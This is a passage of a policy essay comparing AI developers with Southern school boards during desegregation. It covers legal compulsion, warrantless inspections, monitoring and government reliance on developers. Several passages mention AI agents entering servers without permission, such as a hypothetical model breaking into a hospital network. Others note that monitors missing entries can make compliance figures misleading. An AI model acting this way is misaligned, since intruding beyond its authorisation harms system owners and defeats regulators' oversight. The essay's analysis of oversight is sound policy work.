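| Public disclosure | Public bodies whose results people could see | Mostly what a statute or contract requires | Boards |
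| Immunity | Officials had some protection from damages claims | No general immunity | Developers |
| Technical knowledge | Many outsiders could run a school | Few outsiders understand the systems | Boards |

The boards are easier to control on more points than developers are, but the points are not equally important. The first probably matters most. Companies are subject to ordinary law, which the state can back with force, so a court can freeze a developer's bank account or send marshals to its offices without any of the difficulties Madison worried about. Goldsmith and Levinson note that a weak state may fail to enforce its laws against an economically powerful company, but they consider this a much smaller problem than having no enforcer at all.

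American law gives many officials some immunity from damages, which they generally lose if they broke a clearly established rule, on the theory that fear of lawsuits would make them too timid. Developers have no such general protection. California could sue OpenAI for penalties and profits, and OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that it was performing a public duty.

Whether leaders who defy the rules are removed depends on who has the power to remove them. Faubus's voters rewarded him for defying the courts, and many of the Black citizens he harmed could not vote. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 enabled many more Black citizens to vote, which may have changed how some school boards behaved. The public cannot vote on who runs an AI company, and even the company's directors may have less control over this than they appear to. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly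 all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But American regulators can remove a bank's executives and bar them from the industry, and a legislature could give regulators the same power over AI executives.

A developer cannot easily move away, because it would need chips, electricity and staff in the new place and would still have to obey the law wherever it sold its models. Governments can also restrict what it sends abroad. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes letters in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security tells a particular exporter that it needs an extra licence. Still, a developer could train or use a model in a country with weak rules without selling it anywhere. Prince Edward County had no comparable option, because its schools and children stayed in Virginia.

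Financial penalties can influence developers, but only if they are large. The median Southern school district had about 20 per cent of its budget at stake, yet districts often did the minimum. For most developers, the EU's largest fine is 3 per cent of a year's turnover, and the fines in American state AI laws are far smaller. Losing the right to sell a model would cost much more. Competition makes developers harder to influence, because one that delays a release for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. School boards did not compete for customers in this way, although some white families left for private schools when districts desegregated.

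### Searches and closely regulated industries

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. Los Angeles once required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer who asked, and operators who refused could be arrested. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains that the Supreme Court rejected this rule in 2015, by five votes to four, because hotels had no chance to ask for a review before complying. A law that let inspectors read a developer's logs on demand would probably meet the same objection.

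An exception covers closely regulated industries, where a business owner can't expect much privacy from inspectors. The Supreme Court said in the hotel case that it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. Lower courts have added others. In *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (Owens, 2021), a federal appeals court held that California's massage businesses also belonged on the list. In its *Thompson v. Wilson* brief, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that another appeals court has allowed Maine to track lobster boats by satellite, and warns that every closely regulated industry could face similar surveillance.

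When courts decide whether an industry can be subject to surprise inspections, they consider how closely the law already regulates it as well as how dangerous it is. Massage parlours qualify, but AI laboratories might not, because American AI law still consists mostly of duties to publish, report and hire an auditor. A legislature that wanted surprise inspections would have a better chance in court if it first set up licences and detailed safety rules.

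Even then, the law would have to pass the three tests that Judge Hartz applied in a 2024 case about inspections of a Kansas kennel. The government must have a substantial interest, it must need to inspect without a warrant, and the law must limit the inspectors enough to substitute for a warrant. An AI regulator could meet the last test by specifying which records its staff may read, when and for what purpose. The judges let the kennel's owners continue their lawsuit, including their claim that Kansas could not make them give up Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence. A developer would presumably make the same claim.

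Most oversight of AI doesn't need the exception. A regulator can issue a subpoena and let the company challenge it, or ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which Inside Privacy says may require less evidence than a criminal one. The delay these steps cause matters mainly when records may disappear. In the hotel case, the Court suggested that an officer who feared tampering could guard the guest register until a hearing. Preserving the logs of thousands of running agents is harder than guarding a book because it requires the developer's own engineers, so a standing duty to keep logs would be more useful than a power to inspect without notice.

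A school board could have raised almost none of these objections. The Fourth Amendment gives a public body very little protection when another public body asks how many pupils it has.

### Easier to compel, harder to understand?

The comparison suggests that developers are easier to compel than officials but harder to understand. The school records support the point about understanding. From 1956 to 1964, an organisation of Southern newspaper editors listed which districts had desegregated and how many Black pupils attended school with white pupils. The editors did this without special access or engineers to explain the figures, and four decades later economists could use the same figures to check what each district had done. By contrast, nobody outside an AI company can count how often its internal agents have entered servers without permission.

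Trade secrets make this worse by giving a developer a respectable reason to withhold the explanation. The lack of people outside the company who could do the work also makes it worse. In 1975 a federal judge took control of South Boston High School from the city's elected school committee, and the school stayed open under new management. If a judge took over an AI laboratory, the new manager would need most of its existing engineers.

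An intelligence agency is a public body, yet outsiders find it harder to understand than Anthropic. School boards could be evasive too, as their supposedly race-blind admissions rules showed. Federal officials lacked the Black enrolment figures they needed to apply their own 1966 standards exactly. In South Carolina, where Cascio and colleagues could check, the department had delayed payments to only about 28 per cent of the districts that seemed to be breaking the rules. But federal officials knew which figures they were missing and could have collected them by counting children.

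The claim that developers are easier to compel needs a larger correction. Compulsion worked in the South once the authorities began judging districts by the racial makeup of their schools instead of by whether they had a desegregation plan. A judge could order a school board to have no all-Black schools and then check whether any remained. Boards still chose how to comply, and many closed Black schools and dismissed Black teachers, but they could not satisfy the order with a written plan alone.

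A regulator can't yet write an equally clear order for AI. Suppose it tells a developer to cut its agents' unauthorised entries to servers by 90 per cent, and a year later the developer reports 20 entries instead of 200. The regulator can't tell from those figures whether the agents are behaving better or the monitors are missing more. If the monitors caught every entry in the first year and only one in ten in the second, there were still 200 entries in the second year.

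Developers are therefore easier to compel than public officials only when an outsider can recognise compliance, as with paying a fine or handing over a named document. A reluctant organisation with a precise target can be expected to do only enough to meet it, as some districts did when they desegregated just enough to get their grants. If the target is a test score that the developer chose, meeting it may not achieve much.

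### When the government prefers not to act

Developers are easier to compel than public officials, but that helps only if the government wants to compel them. Eisenhower used the army in Little Rock, yet he would not campaign for desegregation. President Kennedy openly supported civil rights but offered only a modest bill in February 1963. Governments today have their own reasons to be lenient with AI companies.

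Governments are also customers of AI developers, so a developer can become essential to a government's other work as well as to its own oversight. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Suppose an agency uses one company's model to search for flaws in the software that runs power stations. The model then breaks into a hospital's network during a test, and the regulator wants to suspend it. If a replacement would take six months to install, the agency will ask the regulator to wait. It will have a good argument, because switching off the model would also leave the power stations less safe.

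Buying from a company can also give the government some control over it, as the school grants gave it some control over schools. It could refuse to buy from any developer that did not admit inspectors or keep its logs. But a $200 million contract, even if the government spent it all in one year, is only 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The threat would be stronger if many agencies and allied governments set the same condition, and more believable if each agency had a second supplier ready, because the company would know the agency could leave.

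Some governments also prefer companies to police themselves. The White House Accord is voluntary. Before Illinois adopted its audit law, the law firm Akerman wrote that the industry had largely operated on voluntary commitments, and that California and New York had no clear way to verify whether a developer followed its own safety framework. According to HSF Kramer, federal oversight increasingly relies on existing powers and informal coordination, with officials reportedly talking to developers before a release. Informal coordination can be faster than a formal order and may be sensible when the law is behind the technology, but outsiders cannot tell whether an official pressed the company hard or simply trusted it.

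The case for self-policing is stronger for AI developers than it was for school boards under desegregation. The boards opposed desegregation, whereas most people at AI companies presumably want their agents to stay out of other people's servers. But a developer that shares the goal of oversight may still dislike the burden, and *Brown II* shows that a government relying on good faith can wait a long time for it.

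If the national government stays inactive, others can act. California has sued OpenAI, the European Commission has asked it questions, and a victim like Hugging Face can publish its logs. These actions are useful, but they resemble the NAACP's lawsuits against one school district at a time. By 1964 courts had ordered desegregation in only 7 per cent of Southern districts. Congress could pass a law that overrides the states, and the European Commission can take a model off the market only in Europe.

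According to Rosenberg, the Kennedy administration changed its mind after police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on Black demonstrators, many of them children, in spring 1963. Photographs of the violence appeared all over the world, and the Civil Rights Act followed a year later. A serious failure inside an AI company might produce no such images, and the public would then have to learn of it from the company or from someone the company had given access.
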